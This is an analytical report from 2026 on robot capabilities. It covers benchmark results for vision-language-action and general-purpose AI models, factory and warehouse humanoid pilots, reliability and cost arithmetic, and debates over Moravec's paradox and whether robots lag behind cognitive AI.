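Simulated tests are cheaper and easier to repeat, and they allow longer tasks. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge had 50 household jobs that took 6.6 minutes on average, according to the winning team's paper, *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025). The 2026 edition has 100 jobs, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal, done by a simulated robot with two arms and simple grippers. People first did every job by operating the simulated robot, which provides a kind of human baseline. A model has 1.5 times their average time to finish, down from twice in 2025.

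*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports one team's own results on the 2026 tasks. The team's full system completed 454 of 1,000 attempts and succeeded at least once on 88 of the 100 jobs. A single model without the rest of the system completed 272 attempts. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026) reports the second-placed team's scores, which varied widely between jobs. That team's robot made microwave popcorn in at least 90% of attempts and reshelved library books in at least 70%, but failed every attempt to make a pizza.

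The best models now succeed nearly 100% of the time on LIBERO, an older simulated test, but *LIBERO-RECOVER* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this shows only how robots do under ideal conditions. A robot working alone also has to notice when it has dropped something and pick it up again. Researchers have rarely measured this ability, so Liu's team collected more than 2,000 situations in which a robot had already failed. In the easiest group, the robot only has to retry the same movement. In others, it has to put a displaced object or its surroundings right before it can continue.

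### What has improved since February 2026

The clearest change is in what general-purpose AI models can do with a robot. In February, Rivière and Denain expected them to help mainly with understanding instructions and planning. By autumn, 901 of Nguyen's trials had compared a general-purpose model with a VLA model on the same task. The general-purpose model got further in 394, the VLA model in 265, and the rest were ties. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were ahead of the VLA models by an average of 11 to 12 percentage points of task progress, while Grok 4.7 was behind. None of the models was reliable, but an AI system with no specialised robot model can now do about as well on an unfamiliar task as one built to control robots.

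Anthropic, which makes Claude, has also tested the two kinds of model together, with general-purpose models as supervisors that can reject a VLA model's proposed movements. The combination still does somewhat worse overall than the VLA model alone, but the strongest supervisors improve results on tasks that the VLA model can't do by itself.

Single models have also become better at handling several tasks. *StarVLA-α* (April 2026) reports 33.6% success on 11 of the RoboChallenge tasks, against 12.7% for π0.5. The π0.5 figure matches an earlier result for a version trained on many tasks at once, with about 50 demonstrations of each. When trained separately for each task, π0.5 had already averaged 41% on the same 11 tasks in 2025, so the new model narrowed the gap between generalist and specialist models but did not set a record.

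Comparing scores from different tests would exaggerate progress. The same base model, π0.5, scored 43% in RoboChallenge in 2025 and between 78% and 94% on Nguyen's three types of arm a year later, so the difference must come mostly from the tasks and the training procedure. Results vary just as much within a single test. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) found success rates of 70% to 95% for moving a pen and 0% to 10% for sorting objects by colour.

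*Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reported a finding from Stanford's AI Index that humanoids fail about 88% of household tasks. The best BEHAVIOR figure above is a 55% failure rate, but a simulated kitchen is easier than a real one, so the two numbers are not evidence of a trend. The humanoid's zero in Nguyen's tests is a better guide to what these machines could do on real household jobs in autumn 2026.

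### Can robots learn dexterity without touch?

Brooks thinks that present training methods can't give robots the dexterity of human hands, however much data companies collect. He mainly criticizes Figure's and Tesla's announced plans to teach humanoids from videos of people working with their hands. He doubts that humanoids with even minimal dexterity will be profitable within ten years.

His argument starts from the great successes of machine learning in speech recognition, image labelling and language models. In each case engineers first put the data into a suitable form, even though the systems seem to have learned from raw data. Speech systems often cut sound into slices of about 25 milliseconds and split each slice into frequency bands, using techniques from telephone engineering that keep what a listener needs. Image systems used a network structure modelled on the visual cortex of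 cats and monkeys. Engineers could do this because people had long been able to record and transmit sounds, pictures and text.

Nobody has a good way to record what a hand feels and play it back. If human dexterity depends on touch, as Johansson's match experiment suggests, then more videos will not give robots all the information they need. Brooks also suspects that robots are learning the wrong kind of thing. Most systems learn to choose the next movement directly from current sensor readings, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

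Brooks has a commercial interest, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and has had to answer investors who prefer humanoids. But he has also built robots for decades and sold thousands of them to factories, so his scepticism comes from experience.

The main reply to Brooks is that other sensors can partly make up for a missing sense of touch. A wrist camera can see an object begin to slide, and a motor working harder than expected shows that the gripper has hit something. Physical Intelligence's robot turned a key in a lock with simple hardware, which Holson called "a crazy hard precision skill especially without any force sensing". Nguyen's robots closed drawers, poured liquids and swept with a dustpan after learning from camera images and joint positions.

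The match experiment only partly supports Brooks. The woman with numb fingertips did light the match, though it took her about four times as long as usual, and a robot that slow could still be useful. However, she could feel forces elsewhere in her hand, so the experiment doesn't show what she could have done by sight alone. Teleoperators are a better comparison, because they usually get little or no touch feedback and can still fold towels and stack cups through a robot. Holson estimates that robots trained by teleoperation are precise only to within 1 to 3 centimetres, which is enough for folding towels.

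The successful arms in these tests all learned by copying teleoperated demonstrations, which include the exact position of each joint, not from human videos alone. Their results therefore don't refute what Brooks says about Figure and Tesla, but they are evidence against the broader idea that robots can learn little that is useful without touch.

Touch data may also become easier to collect. Brooks describes a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT that consists of a glove with a robot hand fixed alongside it. The robot hand copies the wearer's finger movements and records data from its touch sensors, while the wearer feels some of the force through the joints.

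Touch sensing might prevent some of the failures. When Nguyen's team trained models to close a laptop, π0.5 brought the lid almost shut in all 25 attempts but fully closed it in only 17, and MolmoAct2 brought it almost shut in 24 and fully closed it in 7. A person would feel the lid meet the base and push a little more. But the models may have copied the last part of the movement imprecisely, which better training could fix without a new sensor.

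Cameras can replace touch only where they have a clear view. Rivière and Denain chose cabling inside a PC case as a test because the space is cramped and hard to see into. Much repair work on vehicles, pipes and electrical equipment takes place in similar spaces. As of February 2026, no robot had attempted the whole job. If a robot without touch sensors could do it reliably in unfamiliar computers, that would be strong evidence against Brooks's view.

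## Records of robots at work

Outside the laboratory, a robot has to repeat its job on thousands of parts despite oil, changing light and its own wear, and somebody has to help when it gets stuck. Several companies have run robots for months and published some results, but they rarely report how often a person had to step in.

### Humanoids in factories and warehouses

The best-known trial took place at BMW's car plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure reports in *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* that its Figure 02 humanoid ran for more than 1,250 hours during an 11-month deployment and loaded more than 90,000 parts. Its one task was to place sheet-metal parts on a fixture, to within 5 millimetres, so that ordinary robot arms could weld them. Two robots took part, according to Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant*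 (2025).

The 1,250 hours equal 125 ten-hour shifts, or about six months of weekdays, so the total probably covers one workstation with one robot on duty at a time. Each cycle involved three parts, so the robot completed a cycle about every 150 seconds on average, compared with Figure's target of 84 seconds. Either the robot was much slower than planned, or it spent more than 40% of its time waiting for the line.

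Figure also set targets of correct placement in more than 99% of cycles and no human interventions per shift, but did not publish results for either. A ten-hour shift has time for about 430 cycles of 84 seconds, so a robot that just met the accuracy target would still misload about four times a shift. It would have to correct those mistakes itself to meet the intervention target.

BMW Group confirmed in its own statement about an earlier trial of several weeks that the robot had successfully placed the parts. Figure has since begun retiring the model. BMW has been evaluating Hexagon's wheeled robot, AEON, at its Leipzig plant, according to eWeek's *Volvo’s Humanoid Robots Get Their First Factory Assignment Ahead of 2027 Pilot* (2026).

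Agility's Digit, a two-legged robot, has the longest record in a warehouse. The logistics company GXO tried it in late 2023 and signed a multi-year rental contract in June 2024 (Agility Robotics, 2024). Digit lifts plastic totes off wheeled carriers and puts them on a conveyor or stacks them on the floor. By November 2025 it had moved more than 100,000 totes, according to Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* (2025).

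That total is small for 17 months. It averages about 280 totes per working day, which a person taking 20 seconds per tote would finish in about an hour and a half. The robots may have started gradually, and Agility gives no speed, success rate or number of interventions.

In November 2026 GXO announced plans for up to 1,000 Apollo humanoid robots from another maker, Apptronik, over four years, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). The plan depends on successful trials, so GXO was still testing humanoids three years after its first pilot.

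CATL, the Chinese battery maker, claims the best results on a difficult task. Yicai Global's *China's CATL Deploys Embodied Intelligent Robots at Luoyang Battery Plant* reports that robots from the start-up Spirit AI push high-voltage test plugs into finished battery packs there. Rivière and Denain consider this notable because the plugs hang on flexible cables that twist and sag. All About Industries' *Humanoid Robots in Battery Production at CATL* reports that CATL claims a success rate above 99%, human speed and three times the daily workload of manual labour.

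If the robot only matches a person's speed, the tripled workload must come mainly from longer hours, since 24 hours is three eight-hour shifts. CATL's founder has backed Spirit AI, so CATL is not a neutral customer. Caixin Global's *CATL Tests Humanoid Robots on Battery Production Lines* (2025) describes the project as a test and a cautious move into robotics.

ZhaoFeng, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings, uses 15 Kuavo humanoids to load parts. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that in a year they ran for about 1,000 hours and handled more than 60,000 parts, with a success rate above 98%. A robot takes 35 to 40 seconds per part, compared with about 15 seconds for a skilled worker.

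By these numbers, the robots also did little work. One worker taking 15 seconds a part would finish 60,000 parts in 250 hours, or a little over six 40-hour weeks. If the 1,000 hours are the total for all 15 robots, each ran for about 67 hours in the year. If each robot ran for 1,000 hours, it handled only four parts an hour.

Xiaomi reports that humanoids at its car plant succeed 98% of the time at fitting self-tapping nuts, one percentage point behind people, and 90% of the time at sorting console covers and folding bins (Gasgoo's *"Cyber Workers" Building Cars* (2026)). Public evidence about UBTECH's robots is thinner, although the company has sold more than a thousand full-size machines. According to an automatically generated digest accompanying the Caixin article, UBTECH has worked with BYD, Nio and Zeekr on inspecting, sorting and carrying, and humanoid demonstrations in factories typically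 last less than a month and involve simple, repetitive tasks.

### Robots built for one kind of work

Robots without legs or human-like hands have a stronger commercial record. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, picks goods from storage shelves and puts new stock away, including fragile items such as bags of sweets. Rivière and Denain say it works at close to a person's speed on each operation. It works in an area without people and calls for help in the rare cases it can't handle.

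Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do, but an employee must first bring it to the right place. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse robots succeed more than 99% of the time. The rate may be as high as 99.9%, but this is a general estimate, not a measurement of either machine.

DYNA Robotics' robots folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed a quality check. That is about 2,200 towels a day. At the pace of DYNA's earlier napkin test, one robot working around the clock would have folded fewer than 900 a day, so the company either used several robots or folded faster.

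| Robot | Task | Hours or volume | Success rate | Speed against a person | Human help | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02 | Loading sheet metal | 1,250 hours; 90,000 parts | Target only: above 99% | Not given | Target only: none per shift | Maker |
| Digit | Moving totes | 100,000 totes | Not given | Not given | Not given | Maker |
| Spirit AI's robot | Connecting test plugs | Not given | Above 99% | About equal | Not given | Customer with ties to the maker |
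| Kuavo | Loading bearing parts | 1,000 hours; 60,000 parts | Above 98% | 2.3 to 2.7 times slower | Not given | Press |
| UBTECH's humanoids | Inspecting, sorting, carrying | Usually under a month | Not given | Not given | Not given | Press |
| Vulcan | Picking and stowing goods | Not given | Probably above 99% | Close to equal | Rare | Outside review |
| Stretch | Unloading boxes | Not given | Probably above 99% | Apparently faster | Staff move it into place | Outside review |
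| DYNA's robots | Folding towels | 200,000 towels | 99% pass inspection | Not given | Not given | Maker |

### How reliability limits the number of robots per person

A robot with a 99% success rate can still fail often because it repeats its task so many times. If it performs one action every 10 seconds, it fails about every 17 minutes. At a 99.9% success rate, it fails about every 2 hours 47 minutes.

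The number of robots that one person can look after is then roughly

robots per person = time between failures ÷ time to fix a failure

If each failure takes a person two minutes, including the walk to the robot, the results are:

| Success rate | Time between failures | Robots per person, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 min 40 s | Fewer than 1 |
| 98% | 8 min 20 s | 4 |
| 99% | 16 min 40 s | 8 |
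| 99.9% | 2 h 47 min | 83 |

In practice the numbers would be lower, because robots sometimes fail at the same moment and one has to wait for help. But a robot that notices its mistake and tries again may not need a person, and slower robots fail less often per hour.

Slow speed and failures reduce the labor that robots save in ZhaoFeng's workshop. With 98% success and a cycle of about 37 seconds, each Kuavo fails about every half hour, so 15 robots running together would produce a failure roughly every two minutes. If a person had to fix every one, that would be a full-time job. The robots are about 2.5 times slower than people, so 15 of them do the work of six workers, and the net saving would be five workers.

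The difference between 99% and 99.9% would be very large for an AI system operating without people. By the same calculation, a million robots would need about 120,000 helpers on duty at any time at 99%, and about 12,000 at 99.9%. Other robots could be those helpers only if they could handle surprises such as a jammed part.

Driverless taxis offer the best public figures on human oversight. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that in February 2026 about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The fleet drove about 4 million miles a week, so if the cars averaged 15 miles an hour, about 1,600 were moving at any moment, or 23 per agent. According to Waymo, the agents advise the software and don't steer the car. The 70 don't include the people who clean, charge and repair the cars.

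Senator Markey's office (2026) asked Waymo, Tesla, Zoox and four other American operators, among other things, how often remote agents have to help their vehicles, and described the agents' role as little understood. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey then asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate. Loki Robotics, whose cleaning robots have worked eight-hour shifts in offices and on campuses, acknowledges that many unusual cases needed a remote operator.

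### Batteries, breakdowns and cost

Few mobile robots can work a full shift without recharging. Rivière and Denain give running times of about two hours for the best four-legged robots and 10 to 20 hours for wheeled ones. Among humanoids, UBTECH's lifelike U1 companion lasts two to four hours even in its top version, according to The Standard's *Humanoid AI companions disappoint buyers with limited capabilities*. AEON lasts five hours. The S1, a heavy-load robot from Galbot that CATL has begun to use, lasts eight (AutoTechInsight's *CATL partners Galbot to deploy humanoid robots on battery production line*).

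Battery life is probably the easiest of these limits to work around. Hexagon advertises a one-minute automatic battery swap for AEON, and Agility is aiming for the next Digit to work 20-hour days by using fast charging. Sustained strength may be harder to improve. AEON can lift 15 kilograms briefly but carry only 8 continuously, less than the 10 Volvo quotes for the machines it is training in Belgium.

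Makers publish much less about breakdowns. Figure reports "minimal hardware failures" at BMW but gives no number. The forearm failed most often, because it packs wrist motors, wiring and electronics into a small, hot space, and Figure redesigned the wrist electronics for its next model. City News Service reports that Kuavo's average time between failures meets the required standard, but does not say what that standard is. Without such figures, no one can estimate how many mechanics a large humanoid fleet would need. CATL and Galbot are planning service standards, which suggests that the repair trade is at an early stage.

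Purchase prices are easier to find. Stretch costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000. According to a study by the consultancy Nexery, cited in Centrum.cz's Czech report *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*, a humanoid system costs 2.2 to 4.9 million koruna, or about $105,000 to $230,000 at 21 koruna to the dollar.

The cost per hour depends mostly on how many hours the robot works. Suppose a $150,000 humanoid lasts five years, which is a guess. The purchase price comes to $5 an hour if it runs 6,000 hours a year, and $24 an hour if it runs 1,250. A robot that takes 2.5 times as long as a person to do the same work would then cost $12.50 or $60 for each hour of human work it replaced, before power and repairs.

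A helper paid $30 an hour also adds nearly $4 to each robot's hourly cost when supervising eight robots, but less than 40 cents when supervising 83. At the higher reliability and with long hours, a humanoid could therefore be cheaper than a worker in a rich country. Nexery expects prices to fall to about 1.3 million koruna by the end of the decade, when it expects robots in labour-intensive plants to pay for themselves within a year. According to Centrum.cz, nobody has yet publicly demonstrated a payback on a car assembly line.

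### Limits of company-reported pilots

Companies choose which pilots to publicise and have little reason to announce failed ones, so the published cases are probably better than average. Companies also tend to report totals, such as parts loaded or miles covered, which grow even when a robot is slow or needs constant help.

Most of the published totals also lack a human comparison. Centrum.cz notes that BMW's 72 parts an hour can't be judged as fast or slow because car makers almost never publish cycle times for people and humanoids side by side. It adds that a different part or an unexpected situation can make a humanoid slow down or stop. *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026) reports similar complaints from Chinese industry executives about machines that struggle outside programmed routines.

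Orders are somewhat better evidence, since a customer has to pay, but they are weaker evidence in China, where the state is a major buyer. VietTimes' *Robot hình người Trung Quốc bị nghi “thổi phồng” doanh thu* (2026) cites a review by the Chinese outlet The Paper of 30 tenders for humanoids, in which state-owned companies paid 74% of the total value. It also describes data centres that local governments and robot makers set up together and that then buy robots from those makers. Such purchases are little evidence that the robots do useful work.

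Renault, which runs 11,000 conventional robots, maintains that human dexterity is irreplaceable. Yet it has invested in the humanoid maker Wandercraft and wants to go from 10 humanoids at the end of 2026 to 350 at the end of 2027. Reaching that number and then ordering more would be stronger evidence that the robots are useful than any figure from a pilot.

Independent checks of robots at work are rare and narrow. New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker* (2026) lists Digit as the first humanoid to pass a working-site audit by a laboratory that the American workplace safety regulator recognises. The audit covered safety, not productivity.

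Driverless taxi data suggest what better reporting could add. Waymo has to report to California's regulator, and its figures show a record 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026. The same figures show that nearly half of the miles had no passenger, as Hubbard (2026) notes in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. No humanoid maker faces a comparable requirement to publish its idle time.

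### From prototype to fleet

Delivery robots and driverless taxis have been in development for longer than today's humanoids, so they give some idea of how long it takes to get from a working prototype to a large fleet. Starship Technologies, which makes six-wheeled robots that carry food along pavements, needed twelve years of development to bring its cost close to £1 per delivery, by its own account in Stenlund (2026), *Robot med sex hjul levererar pizza billigare än människor*. In June 2026 it ended its service on more than 60 American college campuses and began moving 1,200 robots to cities, according to King (2026), *Delivery Robots Abandon College Campuses Like A Failed Military Occupation*. Starship Technologies (2026) presented this as a shift towards supermarkets and hot food. The robots worked on campuses, but the company evidently thought other customers would be more profitable.

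Its competitor Serve Robotics claims to complete 99.9% of its deliveries, yet it earned only $2.8 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Benzinga's *Serve Robotics Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). A delivery may count as completed even if a remote operator helped, so the 99.9% doesn't necessarily measure autonomy.

Zipline (2026), which spent ten years building a drone network that supplies hospitals, reports more than 20 million items delivered and 135 million miles flown. It now plans a million deliveries a day with Uber. At that rate, if each delivery carried one item, it would take about three weeks to deliver as many items as it has so far.

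Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By October 2026 it had about 4,000 cars, according to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (2026). Over 271 million miles up to June 2026, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, according to company data reported in El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026).

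Waymo's expansion over the next year will test how quickly a fleet can grow once the technology works. From February to October 2026, its fleet grew at a rate that would double its size in about 19 months. The reported plan for 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 requires the fleet to double every six months.

Robots with hands may not take as long as driverless taxis did. A taxi's mistakes can kill, so Waymo had to prove itself one city at a time, while a robot in a fenced-off part of a warehouse mostly risks damaging goods. But Rivière and Denain argue that navigation is the easier problem, because a robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room but not when it grasps a glass. Starship's robots are slow and light, yet they still needed twelve years to approach a competitive price, which suggests that safety is not the only cause of delay.

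## Why robots lag behind AI at cognitive work, and whether the lag is a law

Starship's twelve years of development fit a pattern that roboticists had noticed decades earlier. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests, but that giving them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around was hard and perhaps impossible. If physical skills are lastingly hard for machines, people will keep their advantage in them even as AI improves at everything else, but that advantage could disappear if robots lag only because they lack data, money or better hands.

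### Moravec's explanation

Moravec believed that a skill feels easy when evolution has had a long time to perfect it. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People find arithmetic hard because their brains are badly suited to it, and a simple circuit can do it far better.

*Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000) estimates how much computing power a robot needs to match human vision. The human retina checks about a million points for edges and movement ten times a second. A robot needs a few hundred instructions for each check, so matching the retina takes more than 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). Scaling up to the whole brain gives almost 100 million MIPS. From 1960 to 1990, AI researchers mostly worked with computers that managed about 1 MIPS, which was enough for logic puzzles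 but far too little for vision.

On this account, the lag came from a shortage of computing power, and Moravec thought two or three more decades of growth would close the gap. He thought robots able to do almost any simple chore might arrive by 2010. He correctly predicted robot vacuum cleaners that find their own way around a home and return to a dock to recharge, but the more general robots didn't arrive.

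Computers have since reached his target. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, estimates that the brain performs between 10^14 and 10^16 operations per second, about as many as one H100, an Nvidia chip for AI. Moravec's figure is equivalent to 10^14. Robots still can't do most chores reliably, so a lack of computing power can be only part of the reason they lag.

### Evolution as a guide to what is hard

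Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, also explained the lag by evolution, but through its effect on how the brain learns. The human genome holds about 400 megabytes of information, while storing the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections would take some 100 terabytes, or 250,000 times as much. Genes therefore can't specify the connections, and evolution can only have shaped the brain's general design and the way it learns. Today's leading AI systems use at least as much computing power as a brain and far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. Erdil concludes that where people still do better, the brain must have better learning algorithms.

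He expects these algorithms to be best for skills that are both old and very important for survival and reproduction, such as seeing and handling objects. Abstract reasoning is too new. Communication is old, but being good at it gave an animal little advantage while others of its species were bad at it.

Erdil also offers a rough test of how soon AI will automate a skill. People differ little at skills that evolution has perfected, so a large gap between average and excellent performers, after equal training, suggests earlier automation. In December 2024 he expected AI to automate the reasoning parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, some art and parts of management first, and the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons later.

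His ordering has held up so far. In August 2026, Binder reported in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that AI systems had begun to produce original proofs on open mathematical problems, and that researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. But the prediction wasn't very demanding, because AI was already improving quickly at mathematics and coding in 2024.

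A reader of Erdil's essay objected that people differ enormously at physical skills too, as Olympic gymnasts show. Another reader replied that walking and running are fairer examples than recent sports. The fastest marathon takes about two hours, and an ordinary 30-year-old could walk the distance in about nine, or 4.5 times as long. The same person would lose to a top chess player even with 4.5 times as long to think.

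That reply creates a different problem for the theory. If evolution has perfected running, it should be especially hard for machines, yet they have learned it quickly. Understanding AI (2026), a newsletter, reports that a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds at a competition in Beijing, faster than Usain Bolt's world record. A year earlier, the best robot took more than 20 seconds. Animals ran long before any of them used tools, so the age of a skill can't explain why robots sprint so much better than they make sandwiches. A flat track is much easier than rough ground, but Rivière and Denain found that navigation is also well ahead of handling in commercial use.

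### The critique of the paradox

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has ever tested the paradox. A proper test would take a broad sample of tasks, rate how hard each is for people and for AI, and see whether the two ratings run in opposite directions. He thinks that researchers see such a pattern because they concentrate on two of the four possible combinations:

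| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Playing tic-tac-toe (usually ignored) | Playing football |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting hit songs (usually ignored) |

Tasks that are easy for both humans and machines are too dull to study, and researchers make little progress on tasks that are hard for both. Once these are excluded, the remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so they will show Moravec's paradox whether or not it holds for tasks in general.

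Narayanan also argues that the paradox has already failed once as a guide. Computer vision used to be a standard example of a task that is easy for people and hard for machines. Around 2012 and 2013, deep learning made computers much better at recognising objects. The main ideas dated from the 1980s, but researchers needed graphics chips to make them work. A similar breakthrough could come in robotics, so he calls it "false comfort" to assume that robots will improve slowly. Investors still repeat the paradox as a rule. Stephanie Zhan, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, told a conference, "What looks hard is easy, but what looks easy is really hard" (Fortune, 2025).

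These arguments weaken the paradox as a forecast, but they don't change the present gap. The Unitree G1 failed all 625 of its attempts at household jobs in autumn 2026, and that result doesn't depend on a theory about evolution. The selection effect also matters less for physical power than for AI in general, because an AI would have to handle its own upkeep to do without people, and the difficulty of that work doesn't depend on what researchers find interesting.

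The vision example is a reason for caution about predicting either that the lag will last or that it will end soon. The breakthrough came 24 years after Moravec's book, and performance then jumped within about a year. But robots that could recognise a towel still couldn't fold it reliably, so a breakthrough in one skill may leave much of a job undone.

Narayanan doubts that reasoning is easy for AI either. He thinks AI does well in closed domains such as chess, where the rules are complete and the program learns at once whether it has won. In law, nobody can give quick and accurate feedback on millions of arguments. This suggests a different dividing line, based on how easily work can be practised and checked. Software and mathematics are mostly easy to practise and check, but repairing a pump is not.

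### Other explanations for the lag

Roboticists have several explanations for the lag that don't depend on evolution. Each implies a different way for the lag to end and different jobs that robots should be able to do first.

| Suspected cause | What would shrink the lag | What robots should learn first |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data | Large fleets that record their work | Skills that simulators reproduce well |
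| Poor hands and sensors | Better hardware | Jobs that need little touch or force |
| Slow physical trials | More robots practising at once | Jobs that are quick to repeat and reset |
| Less investment | More money | Jobs with paying customers |

Of the explanations for the lag, a lack of training data has the clearest numbers. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the material that trains a large vision-language model. The largest set of robot data he knew of came to about one year. Robots need video matched with the exact movements of their motors, and the internet doesn't contain it. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but researchers can't yet recover finger movements from it precisely enough.

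Goldberg says simulated data works well for flying, walking and even backflips, because simulators model these movements well. It works badly for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimetre can mean a dropped glass. This difference explains the sprinting robots better than evolution does. Brian Machado, a robotics executive, told Understanding AI that dancing is comparatively simple because "the floor doesn't do anything."

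Goldberg's remark that the gap would take 100,000 years to close at the current rate illustrates its size, but the rate is already changing. By Counterpoint's figures, about 6,000 of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to data production and research. If each recorded 2,000 hours a year, they would produce almost 1,400 years of data annually. If that fleet doubled every year, it would have recorded 100,000 years of data in a little over six years. By then it would have nearly 400,000 robots, most of them presumably with a human operator, so the data would be expensive.

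Robots might also need much less data than language models. A 30-year-old has learned from only 30 years of experience. In August 2026 the American start-up Generalist said that its latest model could do a new task after one human demonstration, and Skild AI then made a similar claim for tasks of up to ten minutes. If these company claims hold up on a wide range of tasks, the data gap will matter much less than Goldberg suggests.

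He proposes building robots for narrow jobs with conventional engineering and letting them collect data while they earn money. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of robot data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. Even though he has a stake in the narrow approach, he expects learned, general-purpose robots to win eventually. According to The Robot Report, Elon Musk and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expect capable humanoids within a few years.

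It is harder to tell how much of the lag comes from poor hands and sensors, which Brooks blames, and how much from poor software. The G1's success under teleoperation suggests software was the main obstacle in light household jobs. Hardware can matter more in longer or heavier work. Reyk Knuhtsen, an analyst quoted by Understanding AI, says the G1 can work for 5 to 15 minutes before it needs about 10 minutes to cool down. Better software might reduce the strain, but small motors will still overheat.

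Spending more money can reduce the delay caused by slow physical trials. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) notes that developers can copy a software environment, run many copies in parallel and reset them, an advantage lost with physical robots. If a robot needed three minutes to attempt a task and have the objects put back, it would make 400 attempts in a 20-hour day, and a hundred robots would need 25 days to make a million. A software company could run as many short tests in far less time. The delay is tolerable for one robot task but adds up over thousands.

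*AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics*, a 2023 Atlantic article, attributes the lag partly to unequal resources. Investors and the Chinese state have since put a great deal of money into robots. That money should also buy data, better hands and more trials, so a lack of investment may lie behind the other causes. If robots are still far behind after several more years of heavy spending, this explanation will look much weaker.

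### Could an AI that does remote work run a robot?

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, expects the lag to end once AI can do every job that people do remotely. He argues that an AI able to do all remote jobs would also have the skills to operate machinery, because some of those jobs, such as animation and mechanical engineering, require spatial reasoning and predicting how objects will move. Machines under good control can already do difficult work. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have since performed surgery and built underwater structures by remote control.

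An AI that could do every remote job could, almost by definition, operate robots, because operating a robot from a distance is itself a remote job. The main disagreement is about whether AI will reach that point soon and what happens before it does. Binder himself says that current systems are not close to doing all human cognitive work. Before AI can do every remote job, it could become extremely good at programming, research and persuasion, yet might still be physically clumsy.

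Speed is one obstacle. *Action Windows Are Inherently Temporal* (2026) describes tests in which a robot has to act within a short period. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0% in real time because it spent too much of each task computing. When the testers cut its computing time to a tenth, it scored 23.3%, and at a hundredth it scored 46.1%. Human operators scored 85.4% in real time. In some of the attempts scored as zero, the model got the first step right but then ran out of time. Faster chips would help, but even with computing time cut a hundredfold, the model scored well below people. *Roboclock* (2026), a set of 60 time-limited tasks, treats physical skill, transfer and quick reactions as separate problems.

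An AI that only matched human teleoperators would also share their limits, including the lack of touch. Binder replies that simple hands are often enough. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable. They do get some feedback that the robots lack, because they feel the pull of the cable through a shoulder harness. Binder also points out that in a new factory designed for machines, engineers could mount each tool directly on a robot arm and do without hands. But an AI that took over today's power grid would have to maintain equipment designed for human hands.

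Robots would still break down even if a clever AI controlled them. Agility found that some of its Digit robots fell over when they crouched, because a circuit board in the leg had slowly bent until a cable came loose. An AI might have diagnosed the fault faster than people did, but a person or machine would still have had to replace the part.

The best evidence for Binder's view is the progress of general-purpose AI models at controlling robots. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (2026) tested such models on six handling tasks, with 20 trials of each, and found that the best average score doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026. The models weren't built mainly for robots, so their improvement is roughly what Binder would predict. However, the period covers little more than two doublings, and a score can't keep doubling once it nears 100%. Some models that performed very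 poorly improved quickly, but this is weak evidence about when any of them will be reliable.

### Comparing the pace of progress

No existing measure compares cognitive and physical progress like for like. The closest is the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, found that few tests report how long their tasks take people, so researchers can't calculate time horizons for most fields.

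METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated AI time horizons in several fields, including one physical skill, driving. The table lists these figures alongside other robotics measures and their dates.

| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, software | Mid-2025 estimate | Doubles about every 4 months |
| Time horizon, operating computer programs by sight | Mid-2025 estimate | Similar rate, from a level 40 to 100 times lower |
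| Tesla's self-driving | Mid-2025 estimate | Doubles about every 20 months |
| General AI models' score on six robot tasks | July to October 2026 | Doubles about every 54 days |
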